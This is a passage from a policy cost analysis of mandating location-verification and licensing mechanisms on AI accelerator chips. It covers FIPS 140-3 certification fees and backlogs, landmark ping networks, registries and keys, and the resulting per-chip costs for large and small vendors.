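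A mandate that required only "FIPS 140-3 validation" would leave out the most expensive decision, which is the security level. A vendor could comply at Level 1 with ordinary parts, while Level 4 would need some of the sensors and power supplies used in a supervised enclosure.

### What a certificate costs

Government fees are a small part of the total cost, though they have risen quickly. NIST (2026) charges $16,000 to review a new module at FIPS Level 1, $17,000 at Level 2, $17,500 at Level 3 and $19,000 at Level 4. A full entropy validation costs another $5,500, so the fees for a chip at Level 2 would be $22,500, plus up to $5,500 in extended fees if its reports were unusually complex or poor. The Level 2 fee was $8,000 in October 2016 and $10,000 two years later.

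Laboratory and consultant prices are much harder to establish. Menting (2025) gives the figure most relevant to hardware in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a note by the market research firm ABI Research on makers of hardware security modules (dedicated devices for guarding cryptographic keys). Menting writes that certification "can easily reach" $200,000 or more in government, laboratory and consultancy charges. Testing the new quantum-resistant algorithms can add $100,000 or more, including some internal preparation.

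ABI Research sells its analysis to the industry and does not break these totals down. Many other public descriptions of the process come from firms that sell services related to it, such as Corsec, a consultancy, and Lightship, a laboratory. Lawlor says only that laboratory fees "can be significant". Vendors should treat $200,000 as a rough market figure until they have a quotation.

The vendor's own staff may cost more than all the outside firms together. They write the documents, prepare test versions of the chip, answer the reviewers and fix any problems the laboratory finds. Two engineers doing this for a year would cost $600,000, at the $300,000 salary assumed for the design work.

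| Item, for a new chip at FIPS Level 2 | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NIST review and entropy fees | $22,500 | Published schedule |
| Laboratory and consultants | $177,500 | Menting's $200,000, less the NIST fees |
| Tests of quantum-resistant algorithms | $100,000 | Menting |
| Vendor's staff | $600,000 | Assumption |
| Total | $900,000 | |

Only the first row is a published price. The total may count some staff time twice, since Menting's $100,000 includes internal work, but both of Menting's figures are minimums, and FIPS Levels 3 and 4 would need more physical testing. Even so, $900,000 is only about a sixth of the $5.5 million in the earlier example of design work. A vendor with existing revenue can manage that cost, but the time is a bigger problem.

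### Do certificates take 18 to 30 months?

Menting said in July 2025 that the whole process took 18 to 30 months and that modules waited close to two years for a review to begin. Keyfactor, which sells security software, gives the same range for 2026 on its page *FIPS 140-3*.

The sec-certs project keeps dated copies of NIST's two public lists, which make it possible to test these claims. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network-chip module, for example, gives the module's stage on each recorded date (MIP stands for "modules in process"). Some dates are missing from the archive, so most of the durations below are minimums.

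| Hardware module | Days on the government's list | Days before review began | Last recorded event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google storage-encryption block (FIPS 140-2) | At least 1,177 | 181 | Still listed, September 2024 | sec-certs |
| AWS Nitro security engine | At least 377 | 329 | Final stage, June 2026 | sec-certs |
| Intel network-chip module | At least 341 | 250 | Final stage, May 2026 | sec-certs |
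| Nvidia H100 | Under 290 | Unknown | Certificate, July 2026 | sec-certs, NIST |
| AMD "Granite Ridge" security processor | At least 125 | Unknown | Certificate, November 2026 | sec-certs, NIST |
| Nvidia Vera PSC | 94 | 26 | Certificate, November 2026 | sec-certs, NIST |

The Intel and AWS modules joined the list in mid-2025, just before Menting wrote. They waited eight and eleven months for review to begin, which is long but well under two years. The rest of the process took about three months for Intel and less than two for AWS. The Google block is an outlier because it spent 721 days in "finalization", a stage that usually comes right before the certificate. The archive does not explain the delay.

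Certification can take about three months when there is no queue. Nvidia's Vera PSC module entered the process on 21 August 2026, reached a reviewer within four weeks and received its certificate on 23 November.

These durations leave out the laboratory stage, which can be longer. The AWS module spent at least 246 days at that stage, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* (IUT stands for implementation under test), bringing its total to more than 20 months. The H100 was with a laboratory from 22 February 2024 until at least mid-October 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. It received its certificate on 28 July 2026, about 29 months after it was first listed, and nearly 20 of those months passed before the government had a report to review. Other hardware has spent about as long at the laboratory stage. A Google encryption engine was on the laboratory list for at least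 683 days by sec-certs' count, and an Intel management-engine module that joined in April 2024 was still on it in sec-certs' copy from December 2025.

The two cases that can be followed from start to finish took roughly 18 to 30 months, but that is a poor measure of the work involved. Lawlor estimates that testing a typical module at FIPS Level 1 takes two to four months. The rest of a module's time on the laboratory list may go on missing documents, failed tests or a vendor that signed up before it was ready. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) says the CMVP has no detailed information about a module at this stage and does not know when a report will arrive, so NIST can't tell which of these is responsible.

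A well-prepared vendor could now finish much faster. If the Vera PSC had needed Lawlor's two to four months of testing, the whole process would have taken five to seven months. But Nvidia had already been through the process with the H100 and had chosen a much smaller boundary, so a startup submitting its first chip would be rash to plan on seven months.

### The backlog, and the plan to clear it

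The long waits followed a change of standard. The CMVP began accepting submissions under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and stopped accepting most new FIPS 140-2 modules a year later. Vendors had to learn the new rules while reviewers handled submissions under both standards. By October 2023, the government's part of the process took 647 days for FIPS 140-3 modules, and by May 2024 it took 728, according to figures from an Amazon monitoring project in Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. Early in 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard.

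The CMVP responded with interim validations. From June 2024, vendors that had submitted a module before the start of that year could request a certificate based on a lighter review, valid for two years instead of five. atsec, another testing laboratory, says in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that these certificates offer "reduced assurance" because reviewers examined the modules less rigorously. A regulator whose certification scheme falls behind may face the same choice between delaying products and checking them less.

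The relief was temporary, and Lawlor reported in October 2025 that the 2024 measures had not significantly shortened the process. About 15 people ran the programme, which had issued seven certificates in August and September. A government shutdown had also just begun. Reviewers could keep working, but the administrative staff who processed fees could not. The CMVP nevertheless planned to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026, partly by concentrating reviews on selected modules.

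sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) from February, together with later copies, shows how that went.

| Date | Modules in process | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 236 | Lawlor |
| 9 February 2026 | 281 | sec-certs |
| 28 June 2026 | 295 | sec-certs |
| 10 July 2026 | 272 | sec-certs |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 | sec-certs |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 | NIST |

The plan missed its date. The list was longer in late June 2026 than at the start of the year. The first interim certificates were due to expire that month, so some of their holders may have rejoined the list. It then shrank by more than a third in five months. On 30 November, only 13 of the 172 modules that NIST named were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had entered that stage since late October. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025.

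Certificate numbers confirm that NIST is issuing certificates faster. NIST (2025) dates number 5051 to 5 August 2025. AMD's number 5085 expires on 21 October 2030, so NIST must have issued it around 21 October 2025. NIST therefore issued 34 certificates in 11 weeks, or about 13 a month. Between 7 July and 26 November 2026, the numbers rose from 5373 to 5605, or about 50 a month. Some of these certificates required little work, such as those for modules that HP and Splunk describe as based on the OpenSSL project's already validated software, but the increase is too large for such cases to explain all of it.

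Some modules still move slowly. SafeLogic, which sells encryption software, submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). It was still in the comment stage more than six months later. About 50 modules on the November list were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments, so extra government reviewers would not have helped them.

The remaining certificates under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, became historical on 21 September 2026, so federal agencies may keep those modules in existing systems but should not put them into new ones. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, last updated in April, counts more than 1,000 active modules, but the active list had 771 on 4 December.

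In July 2026 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, acknowledged the backlog. It told providers whose replacement modules were still awaiting validation that they could use modules without a current certificate. They could keep the retired module or switch early to one that had not finished validation, as long as they recorded the choice as an open vulnerability.

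### What a FIPS certificate would leave untested

A FIPS certificate would give a regulator useful assurance about a chip's cryptography. It means a laboratory has checked that the signatures are correct, the random numbers are good enough and the module handles its keys as the standard requires. A location report or usage meter depends on all of that, but also on parts that FIPS 140 does not cover.

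FIPS 140 validation does not test whether the data a module signs is true. Suppose a chip has performed 9,000 hours of computation, but its owner has found a way to reset its meter, which sits outside the module's boundary, so that it reads 1,000. The module signs "1,000 hours" with a protected key and an approved algorithm. The verifier then receives a valid signature on a false number, even though the FIPS certificate is still correct.

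Moving the meter inside the boundary would only partly help. The laboratory would, for instance, check the meter's firmware for unauthorised changes, but it would not test whether the meter counts accurately, because FIPS 140 does not require that. Timed location has a similar gap, since the standard can cover the key that signs the reply but not the landmark servers, the assumed signal speed or the rule for treating late answers.

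A deeper difficulty is that the chip's owner is the adversary. The CMVP describes its work as conformance testing, in which a laboratory checks a module against a fixed set of requirements. But an owner who wants to defeat the mechanism will try any attack that might work, including the side-channel attacks that AMD's certificate marks as not applicable.

Keys from outside the chip are another weak point. AMD's certificate disclaims any assurance about the strength of keys loaded into the module, so if a factory injects each chip's identity key, the regulator needs to have the factory audited separately.

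### Common Criteria and attack testing

Common Criteria, which is based on ISO/IEC 15408, can come closer to answering the regulator's question because it has no fixed list of functions. The vendor writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects, against whom and under what conditions. For an accelerator, the vendor could specify that an owner with permanent possession of the chip must not be able to lower the meter's reading. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product against the security target, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

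Because vendors choose which claims to have evaluated, a vendor could leave the meter out of its security target and still get an impressive certificate for the rest of the chip. Regulators deal with this through a protection profile, a common set of claims for one type of product. Somebody would probably have to write a new profile for governance mechanisms, with the chip's owner treated as the attacker, before the first evaluation could begin. Vendors, laboratories and governments would all want a say in it, so the mandate's schedule, rather than any one chip's schedule, should include time to agree on it.

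At higher levels of assurance, evaluators study the product's design for weaknesses and try to exploit them, much as Fraunhofer AISEC did with OpenTitan. They rate each successful attack by the time, skill, equipment, knowledge of the design and number of samples it required. The product passes if every successful attack is harder than those the target level requires it to resist. This resembles Ansari's test for a governance mechanism, that cheating should cost more than compliance.

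The cost depends mostly on specialists' time. If four evaluators work on a chip for nine months at the same $300,000 a year each, their time comes to $900,000, excluding the vendor's own staff and any redesign. The team size and duration are assumptions that a vendor should replace with a laboratory's quotation. Records of FIPS validations can't be used to estimate either, because they cover conformance tests rather than open-ended attacks.

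Larger chips are also harder to evaluate. Laboratories have long experience of attacking smart-card chips, which are small and do few things. An accelerator with 80 billion transistors has far more places to check for weaknesses. A sensible vendor would confine the evaluation to the root of trust and the meter, as makers of Trusted Platform Modules do with their small security chips. That works for Level 2 and perhaps for firmware licensing, but it works badly for Petrie's embedded off-switches because the evaluators would also have to study the surrounding computing circuits.

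A certificate also might not be valid in every country. The countries in the main recognition agreement automatically accept one another's results only at lower levels of assurance. A smaller group of European countries accepts results at higher levels, mainly for smart cards and similar devices. If a universal mandate required high resistance to attack, governments would need a new agreement, or vendors might have to pay for overlapping evaluations.

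The two schemes can share evidence. According to Lawlor, Common Criteria evaluations already use FIPS certificates and the algorithm and entropy tests. A mandate could accept FIPS 140 for the cryptography and require attack testing only for the key store, the meter and the halting mechanism. Vendors would then pay for this expensive testing only where the owner has a reason to cheat.

### How far FIPS 140 is a precedent

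FIPS 140 shows that a government can impose detailed security tests on hardware from hundreds of companies, and that the companies will pay for them. But the rule only restricts what federal agencies can buy. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted, so an agency that needs encryption must buy a validated module.

Nvidia first issued its product brief for the card version of the H100 in September 2022 (NVIDIA, 2023), and the certificate arrived 46 months later. In the meantime, Nvidia sold the H100 around the world and released newer generations. It may have lost some government business because of the delay. If every chip had needed a certificate before it could be sold, the same timetable would have kept the H100 off the market for most of its commercial life.

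Reuse is the most encouraging part of the record. A vendor can use the $2,500 route to move a validated block to another chip, rather than start again with every product. Between August and November 2026, Qualcomm received six certificates for hardware modules called "Crypto Engine Core", presumably versions of one design in different chips. Software companies also put their own names on modules that others have validated. A supplier of root-of-trust blocks could offer accelerator startups a similar arrangement, although each startup would still have to show that it had connected the block properly.

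The precedent is most troubling for security patches. Once a vendor fixes a flaw, the corrected firmware is no longer the version on the certificate. Until the CMVP processes the change, a customer bound by the rule must choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and safer firmware that formally counts as no protection. The route for publicly listed vulnerabilities reduces the problem, but the vendor still has to go through a laboratory and the CMVP. Customers therefore have a reason to delay patches, which helps attackers.

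If a governance mandate made uncertified firmware illegal, an urgent fix to the location software could put every updated accelerator in breach. Letting vendors patch first and certify later would avoid this, but a dishonest vendor could then pass the tests and ship weaker firmware. That risk seems easier to manage, because attestation reveals which firmware a chip is running and a regulator can demand the code afterwards.

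Patches could also overload the certifiers. Suppose vendors release 60 new accelerator designs a year, and each needs four security fixes that year. The designs would add five submissions a month, which seems manageable beside the CMVP's recent 50 certificates but would have been more than a third of its output in autumn 2025. The fixes would add 20 more. These are smaller jobs but more urgent, and they accumulate as older chips stay in use. For a single design, four fixes a year over five years would cost $50,000 in NIST fees, more than twice the original $22,500. Laboratory charges would be extra.

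For the vendor six months from tape-out, the result depends on whether certification can fit into the time before sales begin. If test chips arrive in month *a*, the laboratory takes *b* months, the government takes *g* months and sales should start in month *m*, the delay is

$$\max(0,\; a + b + g - m)$$

The vendor tapes out in month 6 and plans to sell from month 15. Assume the first chips arrive in month 9 and the laboratory needs four months. The H100's record does not separate the laboratory's working time from the government's, so the last row counts the H100's 29 months from the arrival of the chips.

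| Certification experience | Certificate | Delay to first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Four months of testing, then Nvidia's Vera PSC (94 days) | Month 16 | 1 month |
| Four months of testing, then the AWS Nitro module (377 days) | Month 25 | 10 months |
| Nvidia's H100, from laboratory listing to certificate | Month 38 | 23 months |

The vendor can shorten the first part of this wait by preparing its documents and algorithm tests before the chips arrive. It cannot control the government's queue, which has fallen from two years to a few weeks since 2024. The queue could lengthen again if a mandate sent every accelerator vendor to the same laboratories in the same year.

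## Running the mechanism after the chip is sold

A certified chip keeps costing money after it ships, for as long as customers run it. Under a location rule, someone has to time each chip's replies to check its location, record who owns it, protect the keys that authenticate the replies, patch the firmware, and investigate chips that fail a check or stop responding. Much of the cost depends more on how many sites, firmware versions and staff the service has than on how many chips the vendor has sold.

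### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a service of this kind. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the servers that hold the GPUs. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. On GPUs that support attestation, it also requests a signed report on the firmware, and another Nvidia service checks that report against reference values daily or on demand. The system estimates location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

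The service was optional at first but is becoming a condition of doing business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs ("neoclouds"), but gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement also doesn't specify which chip models the rule covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

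The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but smugglers may have moved several times as many chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

A mandatory mechanism would also have to cover Hopper GPUs such as the H100, which Fleet Intelligence does not attest. It would have to deal with owners who remove the agent from their servers, which currently makes the GPU disappear from the dashboard but does not stop it from working.

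The service is free to customers, so its price doesn't show what it costs to run. Nvidia had a head start in building it because it already had monitoring and attestation software and experience operating hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a server seller who said customers in Malaysia would gladly adopt the tool if it helped them get approved for GPUs. The seller was more worried about the separate new export-licensing rules, which had added "an entirely new layer of compliance" for customers who had already passed background checks.

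### How many servers, and at what price?

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the lowest published estimate, less than $1 million to set up a software-based scheme and maintain it for several years. That sum has to cover the landmark servers as well as the firmware. IAPS thinks ordinary servers would be enough, since they only check signatures and time replies. They should sit in data centres with direct, fast connections, preferably in locked cages, and run only the landmark software.

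The number of landmark servers needed depends on how close the permitted places are to the forbidden ones. IAPS expects several per region to be enough for distant regions such as South America, Africa and Western Europe, while East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion. IAPS illustrates this with real network measurements from a landmark in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, which is roughly 1,350 kilometres from Osaka. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away, which rules out very little.

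IAPS concludes that several dozen landmarks would cover the world for this purpose. A larger network might have 100 to 500 servers, each costing an assumed $25,000 a year for space, connection, security and maintenance. The table uses 36 for "several dozen" and five for "several years".

| Network | Servers | Cost per server per year | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, at its $1 million ceiling | 36 | $5,600 (implied) | $200,000 | $1 million |
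| Same network, higher server cost | 36 | $25,000 | $900,000 | $4.5 million |
| Larger network, low end | 100 | $25,000 | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Larger network, high end | 500 | $25,000 | $12.5 million | $62.5 million |

The five-year totals differ by a factor of 12.5 to 62.5. The higher price per server accounts for a factor of 4.5, and the larger number of servers accounts for a factor of 2.8 to 14.

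The server counts differ because a few dozen landmarks can show that a chip is outside China, but it takes more to confirm that the chip is in the right city when its owner manipulates the timing. IAPS says this would require landmarks at several places in each city of interest and would significantly raise the cost. Fifty cities with two to ten servers each would give the range of 100 to 500.

The IAPS estimate looks too low for a standalone service. It implies a budget of $200,000 a year, which would not cover one engineer at the $300,000 assumed for design work, even if the servers were free. The estimate makes sense if a company like Nvidia gives the work to an existing team. Skimping on security would also be risky, because an attacker who controls the landmarks can falsify the measurements. IAPS cites research in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved a chip's calculated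 position by about 700 kilometres.

Even the most expensive network in the table costs only $12.50 a year per chip if it serves a million chips.

### Records, keys and updates

A chip's reply is useful only if the verifier knows which chip sent it and where that chip should be. IAPS describes a central registry that would hold each chip's serial number, buyer and place or country of use. Mobile networks already check each phone's identity number against a list of stolen handsets in a similar way.

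Storing the data costs almost nothing. At a generous 10 kilobytes per chip, records for a million chips would fit on an ordinary phone. Keeping the records accurate is harder. According to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each would have to report the transfer, and so would anyone who later sold the chip second-hand. Missing reports would lead to false accusations against honest buyers and leave dishonest ones untracked.

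The chip protects its own private key, but the vendor has to protect the key that signs firmware. Anyone who stole the signing key could write firmware that misreports the chip's location and still passes secure boot. The usual precaution is to keep the key in a hardware security module with no network connection and require several employees to approve each use. This is manageable for a key that the vendor needs a few times a year.

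Licensing, at Level 3, makes the job much harder because the signing key has to be available all the time. Petrie's embedded off-switches would need 20 billion licences a day for a million chips, or about 230,000 signatures a second, so their key could not stay offline. An outage would also do more harm, because customers' chips stop if the licence server is down for long enough, whereas the regulator only misses a measurement if a landmark server fails. Somebody would therefore have to be on duty at all times. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness, which costs $1.5 million a year at the same assumed salary.

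Firmware also needs support as long as the chips remain in use. The vendor has to test each release on every generation of chip it supports, sign the release and publish new reference values. If the values are late, honest customers who install the update will fail attestation.

Customers bear part of this cost. If a $30,000 accelerator lasts five years, a year's use is worth $6,000. Four updates a year that each stop the chip for an hour would cost its owner about $2.70 in lost computing. Across a million chips, the loss would be $2.7 million a year, slightly more than the annual cost of 100 landmark servers. The loss shrinks if the vendor combines these updates with others that customers would install anyway.

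### False alarms and silent chips

Many honest owners would fail a timing rule that assumes signals travel at the full speed of light, because real networks are often too slow to show that a chip near a landmark is close to it. IAPS estimates from limited experiments with real network data that this could happen in more than half of cases.

The cost of such failures depends on how many of them come from honest owners. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 sites, ten of which hold smuggled chips, and all ten fail the check. If half of the 990 honest sites also fail, the regulator has 505 cases to investigate, and only 2 per cent of them involve smuggled chips. If each case takes an official one week, and an official costs $240,000 a year, as CBO assumes for export-control staff, investigating one round of failures costs about $2.3 million. Reducing the failure rate among honest sites to 1 per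 cent would leave about 20 cases, half of them involving smuggled chips, and lower the cost to about $92,000.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why calibration may help as much as extra servers. IAPS suggests having landmarks ping one another to measure the network's normal speed. A regulator could also record each site's usual reply time and look for sudden changes. That would catch a chip that moved after installation, although a new internet connection could trigger the same alarm. It would not catch a chip that went to the wrong place from the start.

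A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one. The chip may be in a warehouse or a repair shop, its owner may have switched it off to save money, or a smuggler may have disconnected it. The registry therefore needs entries for storage, repair and disposal, and the rule needs to set how long a chip can go without replying before its owner must explain why. Inspectors would need to visit data centres that deliberately have no outside connection, as well as owners whose explanations they doubted.

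### Pings compared with inspections

If inspectors have to visit some sites anyway, a regulator might ask whether inspections alone would be enough. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied this for CSET in *Tracking AI Chips* and a companion cost analysis, comparing five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, methods that infer a position from nearby networks, and timed pings.

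In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four required criteria, which are verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Demonstrations cited by IAPS support that judgement. Researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment and fooled a network-based method for less than $120. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also warns that an owner could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

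CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The ranking is more secure than any estimate of what the money would buy. If smugglers divert *S* chips, and a method costing *C* finds a fraction *q* of them, it detects

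$$\frac{qS}{C}$$

chips per dollar. As long as the costs do not depend much on *S*, it cancels out when one compares two methods. This is fortunate, because nobody knows *S*. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says the hidden part could be 50 per cent or 90 per cent. For the same number of known cases, the second figure implies five times as much smuggling as the first, and so five times as many detections for each dollar.

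Running millions of scenarios tests many combinations of inputs, but it cannot reveal a mistake that every scenario shares. Counting detections also leaves out deterrence. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but calls the size of the effect unknowable.

Pings have serious limitations even where they are the better buy. According to Voltgrid, CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in only a third of a millisecond. A ping also cannot show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible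 at scale. Fleet Intelligence has weakened that claim, but a location check still cannot detect remote rental.

CSET recommends that the Commerce Department initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, and that inspectors follow up on suspicious results. This would allow fewer options than the June text of the Chip Security Act, which also accepts declarations by trusted companies.

### A vendor without such a service

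CSET's ranking might not hold for a small vendor that had to pay for its own landmarks. A startup with 5,000 chips at 20 sites would pay $900,000 a year, or $180 per chip, for a private network of 36 servers at $25,000 each. Inspecting every site once a year, at an assumed $10,000 a visit, would cost $200,000, or $40 per chip. Annual visits would leave long gaps between checks, but a startup would find it hard to justify paying more than four times as much to avoid them.

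A vendor that built the whole service would need the landmark network, software to answer pings, a system for checking attestations, a registry, secure key storage and staff to help customers whose chips fail. Some of this can be bought. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a service for detecting chip smuggling, aimed at companies' compliance teams. An outside supplier can take over much of the checking, but the chip vendor still has to provide a protected key and firmware that signs the replies.

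Sharing the landmarks would save more. If 20 vendors each ran 36 servers, they would spend $18 million a year in total. One shared network would cost $900,000 a year, or $45,000 per vendor. IAPS leaves open whether chip companies or a government agency should verify locations. Either could run a shared network if vendors agreed on how chips should respond to the servers and trusted the operator with information about their customers. A shared network would be a more attractive target for attackers, so some of the savings should go to security.

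Each vendor would still have to sign its own firmware, publish its reference values and fix its own bugs. This is a particular problem with startups, which may close while their chips are still in use. Chips that only report their location would then keep running without security patches, but chips that need renewable licences would stop when their last licence expired. A regulator that required licensing would have to arrange in advance for someone else to hold the keys and continue issuing licences, and decide who would pay for it.

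## Adding up the bill for a large vendor and a small one

The costs of silicon, design, certification and upkeep can now go into a single sum, together with the cost of launching late. A mandate adds

$$k = v + \frac{D + C + O}{N} + \frac{\Pi}{N}$$

to the cost of each chip. Here *v* is the price of the extra silicon, which the vendor pays on every unit. *D* is the design work, *C* the certification, and *O* the cost of running the service while customers use the chips. These three are fixed, or close to it, since a vendor needs roughly the same engineers, certificate and servers for a thousand chips as for a million. *N* is the number of chips of one design that the vendor expects to sell, and *Π* is the profit it loses if the mechanism delays the launch. Lost profit is not a fixed cost, because a vendor with more sales has more to lose.

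### A fixed cost of $5 million

The table assumes that the three fixed costs total $5 million, the extra silicon costs almost nothing and the launch is on time. It compares the resulting cost per chip with two chip prices, because $250 is a larger share of the price of a cheap chip than of an expensive one.

| Chips sold | Added cost per chip | Share of a $30,000 price | Share of a $2,450 price |
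|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $5 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | $250 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | 17% | 204% |

The lower price comes from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company that makes GPUs for training and running AI models. Accelerator startups seldom publish prices, but Iluvatar had to disclose its finances to list its shares in Hong Kong. In the first half of 2025 it shipped 6,200 training chips and 9,500 chips for running models, for about 277 million yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU maker Iluvatar CoreX seeks 475 million in Hong Kong listing* (2025). That averages about 17,600 yuan per chip, or $2,450 at the exchange rate in Yicai Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX's Stock Jumps in Hong Kong Trading Debut*. The training chips presumably sell for more than this average and the chips for running models for less.

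Dividing a fixed cost by the number of chips can also exaggerate the burden on a vendor that sells a few expensive ones. Cerebras makes a wafer-scale processor 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip. If a vendor sold 1,000 such processors at an assumed $500,000 each, the same $5,000 per chip would be 1 per cent of the price. An estimator who knows a design's expected revenue should divide the fixed cost by that revenue as well as by the number of chips.

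### Low and high estimates at Levels 1 and 3

The $5 million is only an illustration. The earlier estimates of silicon, design, certification and upkeep give a range for each level.

In the low case for Level 1, the vendor's chip already has a protected key, the law requires no certificate, and the vendor spends the $1 million that IAPS allows for firmware and several years of servers. In the high case, the vendor must add a root of trust, write the location firmware, obtain a FIPS certificate and run its own network of 500 landmark servers for five years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the cost of a network that size at $12.5 million a year.

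The low case for Level 3 is firmware licensing on a chip that already has suitable hardware. It takes six months, by Petrie's estimate, with an assumed team of ten engineers, and also needs a FIPS certificate and round-the-clock staff for the licence server. The high case is new licensing hardware. It takes four years, the upper end of CNAS's range, which starts at 18 months. The assumed team is 30 engineers, because the work affects the computing circuits, and this case adds attack testing under Common Criteria. Its silicon cost covers a root of trust and Petrie's embedded blocks.

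| Input | Level 1, low | Level 1, high | Level 3, low | Level 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, per chip | $0 | $0.64 | $0 | $3.19 |
| Design | $1 million, including servers | $6.5 million | $1.5 million | $36 million |
| Certification | None | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Five years of operation | Included above | $62.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Total fixed cost | $1 million | $69.9 million | $9.9 million | $45.3 million |

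Dividing by the number of chips gives the added cost for each vendor, before any delay. The percentages are shares of a $30,000 price.

| Chips sold | Level 1, low | Level 1, high | Level 3, low | Level 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $1 (under 0.01%) | $71 (0.2%) | $10 (0.03%) | $48 (0.2%) |
| 20,000 | $50 (0.2%) | $3,496 (12%) | $495 (1.7%) | $2,268 (7.6%) |
| 1,000 | $1,000 (3.3%) | $69,901 (233%) | $9,900 (33%) | $45,303 (151%) |

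Level 1 looks more expensive than Level 3 in the high cases only because it includes the cost of the landmark servers. A Level 3 rule that also checked each chip's location would need a network of these servers too, which would raise its high case to $107.8 million.

A small vendor would share a network, pay for inspections or leave the market rather than build 500 servers for 1,000 chips. The $69,901 is therefore a warning about what a badly written rule could require, not a forecast of what anyone would pay.

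### Which input changes the answer most?

Sales volume has by far the largest effect on the fixed cost per chip. Selling a thousand chips instead of a million multiplies that cost by 1,000, while moving from the low case to the high case multiplies it by 70 at Level 1 and by less than five at Level 3.

Servers are the largest cost at Level 1, making up 89 per cent of the fixed cost in the high case. If 20 vendors shared the same 500 servers, each would pay $3.1 million over five years, and the 20,000-chip vendor's bill would fall from $3,496 a chip to $527. Abolishing the certificate would save that vendor $45 a chip, and eliminating the silicon cost would save it 64 cents a chip. At Level 3, round-the-clock staff account for three-quarters of the low estimate, and design work accounts for four-fifths of the high one.

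Delay works differently. Suppose the vendor earns a gross profit of *m* on each chip (its price minus the cost of making it) and has *T* months to sell the design before newer chips displace it. A delay of *d* months postpones a fraction *d/T* of its sales. If a share *r* of those customers never come back, the loss per planned chip is

$$\frac{\Pi}{N} = m\,r\,\frac{d}{T}$$

Because the number of chips cancels out, a delay costs the large and small vendor the same amount per chip if their prices, margins and customers are alike. This estimate uses a gross profit of $15,000 per chip, half the $30,000 price. That 50 per cent margin falls between the 39 per cent that Quartr's *Registration filing* gives for Cerebras in 2025 and the 54 per cent that Iluvatar CoreX's *Annual Report 2025* implies. A two-year sales window is reasonable, since FuriosaAI, a South Korean accelerator startup, plans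 its next generation within that time, according to KoreaTechDesk.

A six-month delay then costs up to $3,750 per planned chip, or $3.75 billion for the vendor with a million chips. Most of a dominant vendor's customers would probably wait or buy its previous model, but even if nine in ten waited, the loss would be $375 a chip, about five times the $71 in that vendor's highest-cost column. Delay is therefore the biggest cost risk for a large vendor. For a vendor with 1,000 chips, fixed costs exceed the cost of delay in every case except the low one for Level 1.

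### Accelerator startups in 2025 and 2026

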